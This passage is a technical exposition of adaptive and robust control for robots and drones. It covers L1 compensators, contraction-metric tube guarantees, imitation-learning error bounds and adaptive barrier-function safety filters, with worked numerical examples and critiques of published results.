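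In this way, the filter separates estimation from control. Γ sets how fast the estimator runs, and ω sets how much of its output reaches the motors. An engineer can raise Γ as far as the computer allows without making the motor commands more violent. But a high bandwidth makes the machine less tolerant of delay, which limits how far the engineer can raise ω.

### A version for flight computers

The law with Γ is awkward to run on real hardware. In the drone model, the value of 5 million that Lakshmanan and colleagues use in simulation gives an oscillation of about 356 cycles a second, and the flight controller of Wu and colleagues updates only 400 times a second. Wu and colleagues avoid the projection-based law because of its numerical instability. They and Cheng and colleagues recompute the estimate from scratch at every sampling instant and hold it constant in between. If A is −c times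 the identity matrix and T is the sampling time, the lumped error estimate, meaning the estimate of everything missing from the right-hand side of the equation of motion, is

−c e / (exp(cT) − 1).

This is the value whose effect over the next interval exactly cancels what will be left of the current prediction error, so the next prediction error depends only on the model error during that interval.

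The formula underestimates a constant error, returning exp(−cT) times its true value. In the cart-and-pole simulation of Cheng and colleagues, with c = 10 and T = 0.002 s, the estimate is 98 per cent of the true error. In most of their hardware tests, with c = 150 and T = 0.005 s, it is 47 per cent, so the compensator would leave more than half of a constant error in place. Their proof that the estimation error vanishes as T shrinks is sound, but at a given sampling time the designer also has to choose c small enough to keep cT small.

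Fast sampling also amplifies noise, since the law divides by roughly T. At 400 updates a second, a 1 cm/s error in a velocity reading shifts the estimated acceleration error by about 4 m/s² for one interval. The thrust filter of Wu and colleagues, which has a bandwidth of 30 rad/s, passes about 7 per cent of that in one step, or 0.3 m/s².

The sampled law has no built-in limit on the estimate, so Wu and colleagues need bounds on the error for their proof but not to run the controller. The proof also requires a small enough T, and using the same equations is not enough to give an implementation the guarantee. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) uses a sampled L1 compensator for comparison, with filter bandwidths between 2 and 100 rad/s, and explicitly claims no performance bound for it.

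### The drone in a sudden downdraught

Suppose the drone's baseline controller is b = 2(r − x), which corrects height errors at a rate of 2 per second, and a downdraught of 1 m/s begins. With no compensator, the drone settles half a metre (θ/2) below the target and stays there until the downdraught stops.

Now add the compensator, and assume that its estimate is exact from the first instant. The filter still needs time to respond, so the uncancelled part of the downdraught is exp(−ωt). The sag z below the target follows

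dz/dt = −2z + exp(−ωt),

and a drone that starts at its target has

z(t) = (exp(−2t) − exp(−ωt)) / (ω − 2).

| Compensator | Largest sag | Time of largest sag | Lasting sag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 m | approached gradually | 0.5 m |
| ω = 10 rad/s | 0.067 m | 0.20 s | none |
| ω = 50 rad/s | 0.017 m | 0.07 s | none |

Integrating the uncancelled downdraught over time gives a quick check on these figures. The result, 1/ω metres, is how far the drone would sink if the baseline did nothing. The largest sag must be smaller, though not much smaller at high bandwidth, because the push ends before the baseline has time to react.

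A downdraught that keeps strengthening causes a lasting sag because the filter always lags slightly behind it. If the downdraught grows by 0.5 m/s each second, the sag settles at 0.5/(2ω), which is 2.5 cm at 10 rad/s and 5 mm at 50 rad/s. The limit on the error's rate of change therefore directly limits the sag.

### Contraction metrics

The sag calculation relied on the drone's baseline pulling any two trajectories together at a rate of 2 per second. A machine with several interacting states needs a more general version of this property, because its trajectories may converge eventually even though the ordinary distance between them grows at first.

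Contraction theory handles this by changing how it measures distance. A metric assigns a positive definite matrix M(x) to each state and measures a small displacement δ by δᵀM(x)δ. The controlled machine is contracting at rate λ if this quantity always shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt). M is a control contraction metric if some feedback can achieve that. The designer need only check the displacements that the input cannot influence, those with δᵀM(x)g(x) = 0. Lopez and Slotine (2019) explain in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* that the machine must contract naturally in those directions, and that feedback can make it contract in the others.

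*Control Contraction Metrics* (2015) introduced these metrics and stated that having one is enough for a controller to track any trajectory the nominal model can follow, with exponential convergence. Finding such a metric is a convex problem, but finding a control Lyapunov function, the traditional energy-like measure of distance from a target, generally is not. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (2017) added a missing condition on how the metric changes along the input directions. Lakshmanan and colleagues require that change to be zero, which satisfies the condition.

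The distance between two separate states is the length of the shortest path between them under M, and its square is the energy E. If M always lies between m₁ and m₂ times the identity matrix, then

m₁‖p − q‖² ≤ E(p, q) ≤ m₂‖p − q‖².

The baseline controller takes the planned command and adds the smallest correction that makes the energy between the real and planned states shrink at rate 2λ. Finding this correction is a quadratic program, like the one in a safety filter. On the nominal model, the ordinary distance from the plan is then at most √(m₂/m₁) exp(−λt) times its starting value.

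Lopez and Slotine also prove that a metric of this stricter kind found for the nominal model remains valid on the real machine if the error is matched. The test checks only directions that the input can't reach, and a matched error can't reach them either. So the designer can find the metric before knowing anything about d.

### The two radii of the tube

The tube's two radii, ρᵣ and ρₐ, are both measured from the reference system, an idealised version whose compensator receives the exact error. The filter in that compensator still leaves some of the error uncancelled. For a disturbance oscillating at frequency ν, the uncancelled fraction is ν/√(ν² + ω²), so a filter with ω = 10 leaves 20 per cent of a disturbance at 2 rad/s, and one with ω = 50 leaves 4 per cent.

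The first radius limits the distance from the plan to the reference system:

ρᵣ = √(m₂/m₁) ‖x₀* − x₀‖ + ε.

Here x₀* and x₀ are the planned and actual starting states, and ε is an allowance that the designer chooses for the error the filter leaves behind. The energy between the two trajectories decays at rate 2λ but receives a continual push from the uncancelled error. The allowance is large enough if

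ρᵣ² ≥ E₀/m₁ + 2ρG(m₂/m₁) r(ω),

r(ω) = Δ/|ω − 2λ| + (Δₜ + ΔₓV)/(2λω),

where E₀ is the starting energy, G bounds the size of g, and V bounds the speed of the reference state. The first term of r covers the error already present at the start, before the filter has responded, and the second covers later changes. They correspond to the drone's sag in a sudden downdraught and in a strengthening one.

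The second radius, ρₐ, limits the distance from the reference system to the real machine, which exists because the real compensator has to estimate the error. The designer chooses ρₐ freely and then has to satisfy two more conditions:

ζ(ω) < m₁ and √Γ > c / (ρₐ(m₁ − ζ(ω))).

The real and reference machines are in slightly different states, where the error and the metric may differ. The term ζ accounts for this and falls to zero as ω grows. The constant c combines the bounds on the model and the error, and grows with ω.

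The proof of the last condition starts from V = eᵀPe + ‖d̂ − d‖²/Γ, which combines the prediction error and the estimation error. The projection inequality ensures that V can increase only through changes in d, and only while the prediction error is small. This produces the factor 1/√Γ, so halving ρₐ takes about four times the adaptation rate Γ.

Under these conditions, the real state always stays within ρ = ρᵣ + ρₐ of the plan. The guaranteed radius shrinks as the effect of the starting offset dies away. However good the compensator, the radius can never start smaller than √(m₂/m₁) times that offset, so starting the plan at the measured state narrows the tube without any change to the compensator. L1-DRAC extends the same architecture to machines with random noise.

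The theorem's bound is loose for the drone. With the metric M = 1, λ = 2, no starting offset and ideal estimation, the first condition reduces to ρ ≥ 2/(ω − 4) for a 1 m/s downdraught. The guaranteed radius is therefore 33 cm at ω = 10 and 4.3 cm at ω = 50, while the true peaks are 6.7 and 1.7 cm. For ω just above 4, the guaranteed radius becomes very large because the proof replaces an exact expression with a simpler upper limit that is poor there. Nothing special happens to the drone itself at those values.

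### The published simulation

The simulation with the disturbance 0.1 sin 2t shows how the parts of the radius add up. The machine has three states and one input, and no combination of coordinate change and feedback can make its equations linear. Lakshmanan and colleagues numerically find a metric with a convergence rate of 1.0 and bounds m₁ = 3.85 and m₂ = 5.88. The metric is valid while each state stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The machine starts at (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and should settle at the origin. With ε and ρₐ both set to 0.01, they choose ω = 50 and Γ = 5 million.

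The starting point is 0.0173 from the origin, so the guaranteed radius is

ρ = √(5.88/3.85) × 0.0173 + 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 0.041.

The guarantee is about twice the observed error of under 0.02, but most of that error is the starting offset, so the machine barely strayed further from the origin than where it began. The long-run comparison is more informative because the starting offset no longer matters. The guarantee then settles at about 0.033. The filter leaves only 4 per cent of the disturbance, and with good estimation the metric bounds imply that this remainder can push the machine no more than about 0.005 from the origin. In that case, the certified tube is six or seven times wider than it has to be.

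The chosen bandwidth leaves little margin. With the published numbers and the largest starting energy that the metric bounds permit, the first condition requires ω to be at least about 49. A smaller ε would require a faster filter, even though the simulated machine seems to have plenty of room.

The certificate still requires the compensator. With the baseline controller alone, the same metric gives a lasting radius of √(5.88/3.85) × 0.1/1.0, or about 0.124. This radius extends beyond the region where the metric is valid, so it gives no guarantee. In the simulation, the machine kept oscillating under the baseline controller alone.

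### From tracking to staying in the safe set

Lakshmanan and colleagues restrict the planner so that a machine inside the tube also avoids walls and floors. If X is the safe set, the planner may use only states whose surrounding ball of radius ρ lies entirely inside X. Since the machine stays within ρ of the plan, it stays in X.

The drone's plan must therefore stay at least ρ above the floor. By the theorem's figures for a 1 m/s downdraught, a drone with ω = 50 can plan to fly as low as 4.3 cm, whereas a drone with only its baseline controller has to stay half a metre up. In the simulated region of ±0.1, a tube that extends 0.041 to each side of the plan leaves the planner ±0.059.

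Lakshmanan and colleagues also simulate a two-state machine that has to pass an obstacle, with ε = 0.4 and ρₐ = 0.1. The machine hits the obstacle under the baseline alone, although the plan avoids it. With the compensator, it stays in the tube and passes the obstacle.

The planner needs ρ as an input, but some of the constants that determine ρ, such as the largest planned command, depend on the plan. In practice, the designer fixes limits for the planner first. The radius ρ is also a distance in the full state space, so for a quadrotor it mixes metres with metres per second and radians. An obstacle constrains only position, so a designer who uses all of ρ as a position margin may give up more space than necessary.

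A learned policy usually has no separate plan. The natural substitute is the trajectory the policy would produce on the nominal model, which an engineer can simulate to check that it keeps a distance ρ from every constraint. But the tube theorem also needs the baseline to be contracting, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Cheng and colleagues require only that the policy be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its command changes at a limited rate as the state changes. They prove a bound on the estimation error, assuming that the state stays in a known region, but do not prove that the state stays in a tube around the baseline trajectory.

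One of the two ways to close this gap is to train the policy and a metric together and certify the result. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) does this. Its controller evaluates the network only twice for each command, whereas the baseline of Lakshmanan and colleagues has to search for a shortest path.

The other way is to add a stabilising controller between the learned part and the compensator. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network trained on demonstrations to map a robot hand's position to a desired velocity. A quadratic program adds the smallest correction that pulls the hand back towards the learned path, and an L1 compensator cancels the difference between commanded and actual motion. The resulting tube has the same form as before,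 with the sampling time T in place of Γ.

The simplest case in Pathak and colleagues' simulated handwriting tests was a step disturbance in the commanded motion. The stabilising controller reduced the path error to 63 per cent of what it was with the learned system alone, and the compensator reduced it to 12 per cent. They also report improvements when the simulated robot responds sluggishly to commands. The theorem doesn't cover those runs, because it applies to a mismatch that depends only on the hand's position, and a sluggish robot's mismatch also depends on how it has been moving.

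### Errors that depend on the command

The theorem of Lakshmanan and colleagues allows the error d(t, x) to depend on time and the state but not on the command. A weak motor violates this assumption, and so does an incorrect mass in the model, because the resulting acceleration error is proportional to the thrust.

Cheng and colleagues model such errors as an unknown gain that multiplies the command before it reaches the machine. At a gain of 0.6, the machine gets 60 per cent of the policy's command. The compensator treats the missing 40 per cent as an error and raises the command, which also raises the missing amount, until the total command settles at 1/0.6, or 1.67, times the policy's. With ideal estimation, it settles at a rate of 0.6ω, so a weak motor also slows the compensator. If the gain were negative, as with reversed wiring, every correction would make the error larger, so Cheng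 and colleagues have to assume that the sign of the gain is known.

### Errors the input cannot cancel

The sampled compensator estimates both the matched and the unmatched error but uses only the matched estimate. Cheng and colleagues split the estimate into a part in the input's directions, which a command can cancel, and a part perpendicular to them. Only the first part goes through the filter.

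Only the baseline controller tilts a quadrotor against a side wind, and it responds only to errors in position or velocity. The baseline of Wu and colleagues commands 14 newtons of sideways force for each metre of position error along one axis. A steady side force of 1 newton, about a sixth of the drone's weight, would therefore hold it roughly 7 cm off target, whatever the filter bandwidth. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, the compensator brought a quadrotor with damaged propellers or a heavier load close to its ideal path. It also helped in side winds, but the paths still differed visibly from the ideal.

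Wu and colleagues keep a tube guarantee by adding a separate term for the unmatched error. With a perfect start, their conditions require

ρ > kΔ_um,

where Δ_um bounds the unmatched error and k depends only on the drone and its baseline controller. Neither the bandwidth nor the sampling time appears, so a faster compensator can't get the radius below this value. The designer has to accept a wider tube or improve the baseline. Widening the tube works only if the wind is not much stronger further out. Wu and colleagues argue that side wind changes little over a fairly large region, which is plausible in open air and less so near buildings.

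Lopez and Slotine go a little further for errors with a known formula and unknown parameters. They can cancel an error that enters one integration away from the input, such as an unknown load on a machine whose motors take time to respond. The metric must then depend on the parameter estimate, so each update of the estimate changes the measured distance. They show that the command can offset this change for errors one integration away, but this isn't guaranteed for unmatched errors in general. Their result doesn't cover a side wind on a quadrotor, because the turning moments are integrated twice, first into rotation rate and then into tilt, before they affect the sideways force.

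Otherwise the baseline controller has to handle the errors. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) presents a controller designed to limit the effect of bounded disturbances instead of cancelling them. For learned policies, Cheng and colleagues propose randomising unmatched errors, such as side winds, during training so that the policy learns to cope with them. They would leave some or all of the matched errors, such as weak motors, out of training and have the compensator cancel them in flight. The policy would then have a smaller range of conditions to prepare for and could be less cautious.

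## Guarantees for imitated policies: adding policy error to model error

A good compensator makes a machine follow its policy's path accurately, even if that path is wrong because the policy copies its expert poorly. A guarantee about the expert's path must therefore cover policy error as well as model error. Gahlawat and colleagues derive such a guarantee in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*. They train a policy with Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and put the L1-DRAC compensator beneath it.

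### Splitting the imitation gap

They define the total imitation gap as

max over t of E‖Xₜ − xₜ*‖.

Here Xₜ is the state of the real machine under the learned policy and the compensator, xₜ* is the state of the nominal model under the expert, and E averages over starting states and noise. The proof inserts a third trajectory, xₜ, which the nominal model would follow under the learned policy alone. By the triangle inequality,

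total gap ≤ max E‖xₜ − xₜ*‖ + max E‖Xₜ − xₜ‖.

The first term, the policy gap, compares two policies on the same model, so model error doesn't affect it. The second, the uncertainty gap, compares two machines under the same policy and doesn't involve the expert. One can therefore train the policy without accounting for wind and design the compensator without collecting demonstrations for it.

In the drone example, suppose the expert commands 2(r − x) and the learned policy commands the same plus a constant error of 0.1 m/s. On the nominal model, the learned policy settles 5 cm from the target. A sudden downdraught of 1 m/s adds at most 50 cm without a compensator, or 1.7 cm with a fast one (ω = 50 rad/s and ideal estimation), for totals of 55 cm and 6.7 cm. Halving the policy error reduces each total by 2.5 cm, which is under 5% of the total without the compensator and over a third with it.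 These totals can overestimate the error, because an upward policy error would partly offset a downdraught.

### Training on commands and their derivatives

Behaviour cloning measures the policy's error at states that the expert visited. The policy gap depends on the error at states that the learner visits. Gahlawat and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the nominal model contracts at a rate λ under the expert. If the size of g is at most Δ_g, and one chooses the free constant in their result as well as possible, the distance between the learner's path and the expert's is at most

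(Δ_g/λ) × the largest command error along the learner's path.

For the drone this factor is 1/2, which gives the 5 cm above.

TaSIL controls the error along the learner's path through a Taylor expansion around the expert's. Let D be the largest distance between the two paths. At the expert's states, let ε₀ be the largest error in the command and ε₁ the largest error in its derivative, meaning how strongly the command responds to a change of state. The command error along the learner's path is then at most

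ε₀ + ε₁D + LD²,

where L limits the curvature of the two policies. The training loss contains the two quantities that a learner can reduce. For each demonstration it is

½ (largest command error + largest derivative error),

with both maxima taken along the expert's trajectory, and training minimises its average over the demonstrations. Because the loss uses maxima, one bad moment counts in full however long the demonstration is.

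Suppose the drone's policy has ε₀ = 0.1 m/s and ε₁ = 0.5 per second, and that L = 1 in the same units. Then 2D ≤ 0.1 + 0.5D + D², which holds only if D is below 7 cm or above 1.43 m. The two paths start together, so D stays below 7 cm by the continuity argument used earlier for the tube. Matching only the commands would not give this bound. If we know only that neither policy's gain exceeds 2, their slopes can differ by as much as 4, and the condition becomes 2D ≤ 0.1 + 4D, which is true for every distance D.

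A recording alone doesn't determine these derivatives, because it shows how the expert's command changed along the path but not how it would have changed had the machine been off to one side. If the expert is an algorithm, software can differentiate it. For other experts, Gahlawat and colleagues propose fitting a nominal expert policy to the recordings, but its derivatives are only as accurate as the fit. Needing the derivatives is a substantial requirement, since in the worst case that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, the learner lacks roughly this information about how the expert responds in directions the demonstrations never cover.

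Given the derivatives, the bound on the policy gap shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n is the number of whole demonstrations. Many bounds in statistical learning shrink only as 1/√n. Increasing n from 20 to 200 reduces log n / n by a factor of 5.7 and 1/√n by a factor of 3.2.

### The part that more demonstrations cannot shrink

L1-DRAC bounds the uncertainty gap. It uses the sampled predictor and low-pass filter of the previous section and needs no training data, so its bound does not depend on n. With unlimited demonstrations, the guaranteed total falls to the L1-DRAC bound but no lower.

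The guarantee is that, at every time t, the distribution of the real state lies within a known Wasserstein distance ρ of the nominal distribution. The distributions within this distance form a set of the kind described earlier, called an ambiguity set. The distance has order 2p, which means it raises the gaps to the power 2p before averaging them. The earlier example with squared gaps had p = 1, and a larger p gives more weight to rare large gaps.

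Increasing the filter bandwidth ω reduces the radius ρ only up to a point. In the L1-DRAC paper, Gahlawat and colleagues choose ρ first and then look for a bandwidth that achieves it, but the condition on ρ contains noise terms that remain at any bandwidth. The part that the filter reduces falls as 1/√ω, more slowly than the 1/ω of the deterministic tube. They also allow the unknown noise to grow, but no faster than the square root of distance.

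Unmatched error widens the set further. Only contraction counteracts it, so the theorem requires λ to exceed q, a bound on the strength of the unmatched drift. The condition on the radius ρ then has the form (1 − q/λ)ρ² ≥ the remaining terms. If q is three quarters of λ, the required radius is at least twice what it would be without unmatched error.

### What the combined bound assumes

The first difficulty is that TaSIL assumes contraction under the expert, whereas L1-DRAC needs it under the policy that actually runs. A close copy of a contracting expert need not be contracting. For example, a drone policy with an error of 0.1 sin(50(x − r)) m/s never differs from the expert by more than 0.1 m/s, but near the target its error changes by 5 m/s per metre, which exceeds the expert's gain of 2. On the nominal model, a drone placed exactly at the target would stay there. But even the slightest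 downdraught sends the real drone to a new resting height 4 cm lower, where it remains after the compensator has cancelled the downdraught.

TaSIL's derivative term penalises this kind of ripple. If the derivative error is at most 0.5 per second, the learned drone still contracts at 1.5 per second or more at the demonstrated states. Gahlawat and colleagues propose treating the remaining difference as an extra disturbance that grows linearly with the state, and designing L1-DRAC to handle it. They sketch this step but don't derive the resulting conditions, and the disturbance could be large far from the demonstrations, so an engineer should check contraction under the trained network directly.

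L1-DRAC also requires a known bound on the 2p-th moment of the nominal trajectories, which limits how far the trajectories can spread. TaSIL does not provide this bound. Gahlawat and colleagues suggest changing the training loss in future work. For now, they obtain the bound by measuring the gap over the demonstrations' starting states instead of the wider population from which those states were drawn. This works because twenty demonstrations have only twenty starting points, all inside a bounded region.

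With this restatement, the combined bound compares the real machine with the training set, whereas the log n / n rate describes how well the policy generalises to new starting states. For the starting states in the training set, an engineer could simply simulate the policy on the nominal model and measure the gap. The real machine may start elsewhere, but the L1-DRAC radius must exceed the Wasserstein distance between the two starting distributions. If real flights typically start 30 cm from the demonstrated ones, the radius cannot be below 30 cm.

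The nominal model may also come from the demonstrations, which Gahlawat and colleagues record on the real machine. They claim accuracy only on those trajectories and treat the model's remaining fitting error there as negligible, though one could add it to the bound. Everywhere else, the model's error must obey a known growth limit. For a neural network, this requires justifying a limit on its errors at states outside its training data.

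The theorem allows g to vary with time but not with the state. The direction of a quadrotor's thrust depends on its orientation, so the theorem does not directly cover a quadrotor model that includes orientation in the state.

### Risk at an instant and risk over a flight

The total imitation gap is calculated by averaging the gap across flights at each time step, then taking the maximum over time. Suppose every flight lasts 1,000 steps, and each drone strays by 1 m during one randomly chosen step and is otherwise perfect. At any step, only one drone in a thousand is off course, so the average gap is 1 mm. The total imitation gap is therefore also 1 mm, even though every drone strays by 1 m during its flight.

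Gahlawat and colleagues point out that their ambiguity tube, a sequence of such sets through time, is not a set of distributions over whole trajectories. An intermediate result in the same paper is labeled "pathwise", but its probability still refers to one instant at a time.

To turn the bound into a risk, they use Markov's inequality:

P(‖Xₜ − xₜ‖ ≥ κ) ≤ (ρ(p)/κ)²ᵖ,

where ρ(p) is the radius at order 2p. Setting κ to e times ρ(p) makes the right side exp(−2p). For this to be at most δ, p has to be at least ½ ln(1/δ). A risk of 1 per cent gives 2.3, so p = 3.

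A union bound extends this to a whole flight by adding up the risks of all the steps. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1 per cent allows 0.001 per cent per step, which raises p from 3 to 6. The nominal trajectories then need bounded twelfth moments instead of sixth, and the guaranteed distance grows from eρ(3) to eρ(6). Gahlawat and colleagues give a growth rate proportional to p², which would quadruple the distance.

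The designer can also keep p = 3 and accept a larger κ. Markov's inequality then gives 6.8ρ(3) at 0.001 per cent, which is 3.2 times the 2.2ρ(3) at 1 per cent. Raising p to 6 is better only if ρ(6) is less than about 2.5 times ρ(3).

A thousand steps is ten seconds of flight at 100 checks per second. A ten-minute flight would need p = 8, so the required order grows only slowly with flight time. But the union bound doesn't cover the time between checks, and it overestimates the risk because a drone that is off course at one step is usually still off course at the next.

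The risk allowed for the policy gap does not need to be divided among the steps, because without model error TaSIL bounds the largest gap along a whole trajectory. Dividing a 1 per cent risk among 1,000 steps would make the bound a thousand times larger, since it grows as 1/δ. An engineer can instead allow 1 per cent for the policy over the whole flight and another 1 per cent, spread over the steps, for the uncertainty. If the constants stay the same, a tenfold smaller δ still takes 400 demonstrations instead of 20 to keep the same bound.

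### The simulated test

Gahlawat and colleagues test the combination on a simulated system with four states and four inputs. The expert cancels a known neural-network term in the dynamics and adds stabilising feedback. They train the policy on 20 demonstrations from the nominal system. They then add an unknown push and unknown noise, which both grow with distance from the origin, and simulate 100 trajectories.

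The policy worked on the nominal system but became unstable with the model errors. Adding L1-DRAC made the system stable again and kept the imitation gap bounded. However, the system has as many inputs as states, so every error is matched, which is the easiest case for the compensator. Gahlawat and colleagues plot the gaps but give no value of ρ for the example, so the test does not show how tight the guarantee is.

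### Planning with the bound

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* passes the L1-DRAC radius to a planner, which uses it to keep clear of obstacles. The planner repeatedly measures the state, plans 25 steps ahead on the nominal model, and sends the first step to a tracking controller with the compensator. The planner's radius is the sum of the L1-DRAC radius for the machine and a term that covers uncertainty about moving obstacles. Only the obstacle term shrinks as the planner collects more samples of the obstacles' positions.

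The planner must ensure that no distribution within the total radius ρ puts more than a fraction β of its probability inside an obstacle. The cheapest way to move that much probability into the obstacle is to move the outcomes that are already nearest. If d is an outcome's distance from the obstacle, this costs β times the average of d²ᵖ over those outcomes, and the ambiguity set allows a total cost of ρ²ᵖ. The constraint is therefore

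average of d²ᵖ over the nearest fraction β of nominal outcomes ≥ ρ²ᵖ/β.

If all outcomes had the same clearance, a radius of 4 cm and a risk of 5 per cent would require a clearance of 18 cm at p = 1 and 6.6 cm at p = 3. However, the radius is generally larger at a higher order.

In the simulations, a robot moved in a plane among moving obstacles, with β at 5 per cent. The table gives the number of failures in 100 runs, where a failure is a collision, a planning problem with no solution, or a numerical breakdown.

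| Reference path | No model error | Model error, no compensator | Model error, with compensator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Lissajous curve | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Spiral | 2 | 44 | 1 |

The compensator made a large difference, and the tracking cost of successful runs was only 7 to 20 per cent higher than without model error. The paper says the compensator eliminated failures on all four paths, but its results include one failure on the spiral. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

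These runs are weak evidence for the certificate. The researchers chose the radii, between 0.02 and 0.04, by starting from the certified value and then tuning to balance caution against performance. The guarantee applies only if the tuned radius is at least as large as the certified one. The planner also estimated its worst-case average from 40 samples, so at β = 5 per cent it averaged only the two worst.

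The theorem is also limited to the sampling times and does not cover the motion between them. It no longer holds if the planner finds no feasible plan, and nothing in the design prevents this. It also assumes that obstacles move independently of the robot, which is reasonable for drifting debris but not for pedestrians, who step out of the robot's way.

### Learned motion plans

Pathak and colleagues place their tube around the path that their learned model generates for a robot's hand, so the tube bounds only the uncertainty gap in the split above. They leave errors in the learned model to future work.

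Their method needs no access to the robot's joint controllers, which many manufacturers keep closed. Because it works on the hand's velocity, even a disturbance unmatched at the joints appears as matched error.

A disturbed robot may also fall behind schedule. To choose where the hand should go next, Pathak and colleagues compare its recent path with upcoming stretches of the plan, using dynamic time warping, a method for matching sequences that run at different speeds. The controller then aims for the end of the best-matching stretch. If it aimed for the point where the hand should be by now, the hand would take a shortcut to catch up.

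They tested the design on two sets of handwriting demonstrations, LASA for single strokes and IROS for repeating shapes. In tests harder than the step disturbance described earlier, a simulated robot responded sluggishly to commands and was subject to various disturbances. On LASA, the stabilising controller alone left 63 to 71 per cent of the learned model's path error, and adding the compensator reduced this to between 20 and 24 per cent.

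The IROS results varied more. With the new target selection, the stabilising controller left 39 to 65 per cent of the error, and the full design left 4 to 54 per cent. The full design did best against a constant unmatched disturbance and worst against a matched disturbance made up of several sine waves. In the latter case, the compensator lowered the remaining error from 65 to 54 per cent, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either score.

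The error score also uses dynamic time warping, so lateness has little effect on it. The tube theorem limits the hand's distance from where it should be at each moment, so a good score is not evidence that the hand stayed in the tube.

### Imitating an expert with a margin

Another approach is to imitate an expert that is already robustly safe, with a safety margin large enough to absorb the imitation error. The learned policy is then barrier-compliant, meaning its own commands satisfy the barrier condition.

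For the drone, the fixed worst-case filter with α = 1 requires u ≥ 1 − x. If the expert follows the stricter rule u ≥ 1.1 − x, a copy whose command is never more than 0.1 m/s too low still satisfies the original rule, and the drone stays above the floor in any downdraught up to 1 m/s. If the copy's command is up to 0.3 m/s too low, the drone can sink at most 20 cm below the floor. This maximum depth is proportional to the amount by which the copy's error exceeds the 0.1 m/s margin.

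This guarantee holds for the whole flight and requires neither contraction nor an online estimate. Without that estimate, it remains as conservative as the worst-case filter. Even in still air, the expert prevents the drone from hovering below 1.1 m.

The copying error must be small wherever the drone might go, including heights the expert avoids. If the expert's drone starts above 10 cm, it never sinks below that height, even in the strongest permitted downdraught. Ordinary demonstrations would therefore contain no examples from the last 10 cm above the floor, where a mistake matters most. An engineer would have to start some demonstrations there, in a simulator if flying a real drone that low is too risky.

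## Filtering the policy's commands with adaptive barrier functions

A policy trained to keep a safety margin keeps the same margin in still air as in a downdraught. An adaptive barrier filter can in principle do better, because it revises its model of the machine during operation. The usual starting point is a model error with a known formula and constant unknown parameters, so that

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u − Y(x)θ,

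where the matrix Y(x) contains the regressors. For the drone above the floor, Y is 1 and θ is the speed of the downdraught. The filter uses an estimate θ̂ in place of θ, and it has to keep the machine safe while that estimate is still wrong.

### The first adaptive barrier function

Taylor and Ames derived their filter from a method that control engineers had used since the 1990s to stabilise machines with unknown parameters. The filter accepts a command only if

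∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u − Y(x)θ̂) ≥ 0,

so on the estimated model h may never decrease. Meanwhile the estimate follows the adaptation law

dθ̂/dt = Γ Y(x)ᵀ∇h(x),

where Γ is the adaptation gain (a positive definite matrix if there are several parameters). For the drone, the condition is u ≥ θ̂, and the estimate rises at the rate Γ.

The proof uses a composite function, which subtracts a penalty for the estimation error θ̃ = θ̂ − θ from the barrier:

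H = h(x) − θ̃²/(2Γ).

For the drone, dH/dt = (u − θ) − θ̃ = u − θ̂, which the filter keeps non-negative. If H starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and so does h, because h is never smaller than H. To ensure that H starts non-negative, the designer needs a bound c on the initial estimation error and a gain Γ of at least c²/(2h(x₀)), where x₀ is the starting state. A drone that starts at half a metre with an error of up to 1 m/s needs Γ ≥ 1. This minimum leaves no margin. With Γ = 1, an initial estimate of zero and a downdraught of 1 m/s, the drone sinks for exactly one second and touches the floor just as the estimate becomes correct.

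The drawback of this guarantee is that H can rise but never fall. If the policy takes the drone up to 10 m, H rises too, and the filter then prevents the drone from descending by more than the penalty term, which is 25 cm at Γ = 2 if the error stays below 1 m/s. Lopez and colleagues object that the machine must therefore operate in a set that keeps shrinking.

Taylor and Ames avoid the problem in their own simulation by using a barrier that is flat away from the boundary. The barrier equals σ² − (h − σ)² inside a band of width σ and is constant at σ² beyond it. Its gradient is zero where it is flat, so the filter permits any command there and the estimate stops changing. They used this barrier on a simulated car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, with initial friction estimates ten times too large. Such estimates are dangerous because they overstate how much friction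 will slow the car. A simple speed controller broke the constraint, and so did an optimising controller with an ordinary barrier. Both controllers satisfied the constraint when they used the adaptive barrier.

However, the flat barrier makes the command chatter. Suppose a drone with a 20 cm band and the minimum gain for it, 12.5, sinks into the band in a downdraught of 0.4 m/s, with an initial estimate of zero. The estimate climbs, and the drone turns round 8 cm into the band. By the time it is back at the top, the estimate has reached 0.8 m/s, twice the true value. The drone sinks when it is just above the edge, because the filter passes the policy's command of zero, and rises when it is just below, because the filter commands 0.8 m/s, so the command jumps between the two values as fast as the hardware allows. Lopez and colleagues trace this to the controller, which is not Lipschitz continuous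 at the edge of the band. The safety theorem requires that continuity.

### Relaxing the condition

Relaxing the filter's condition by replacing the zero on its right-hand side with −α(h), as in an ordinary barrier filter, can make the filter unsafe. For the drone with α(h) = h, the relaxed filter is u ≥ θ̂ − x. Suppose the drone starts 25 cm up with Γ = 2, which meets the minimum gain, and the downdraught is 1 m/s. If the initial estimate and the policy's command are both zero, the drone sinks to about 2 cm below the floor before the estimate catches up.

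Taylor and Ames found a worse failure in the system dx/dt = θ + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1. Under one controller that meets the relaxed condition, the state and the estimation error form an oscillator of the same family as the van der Pol circuit. They spiral outwards to a loop that extends beyond the safe interval. For any gain and any smooth α, every run eventually leaves the interval unless it starts exactly at the centre with a perfect estimate.

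The reason is that the quantity needing protection is H, which the filter can't compute because it contains the unknown error. Since h is at least as large as H, −α(h) permits a faster fall than −α(H) would. Lopez and colleagues solve this by finding something computable that is never larger than H. Let ϑ be the largest possible estimation error, and define the margin

m = ϑ²/(2Γ), or ½ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ with several parameters.

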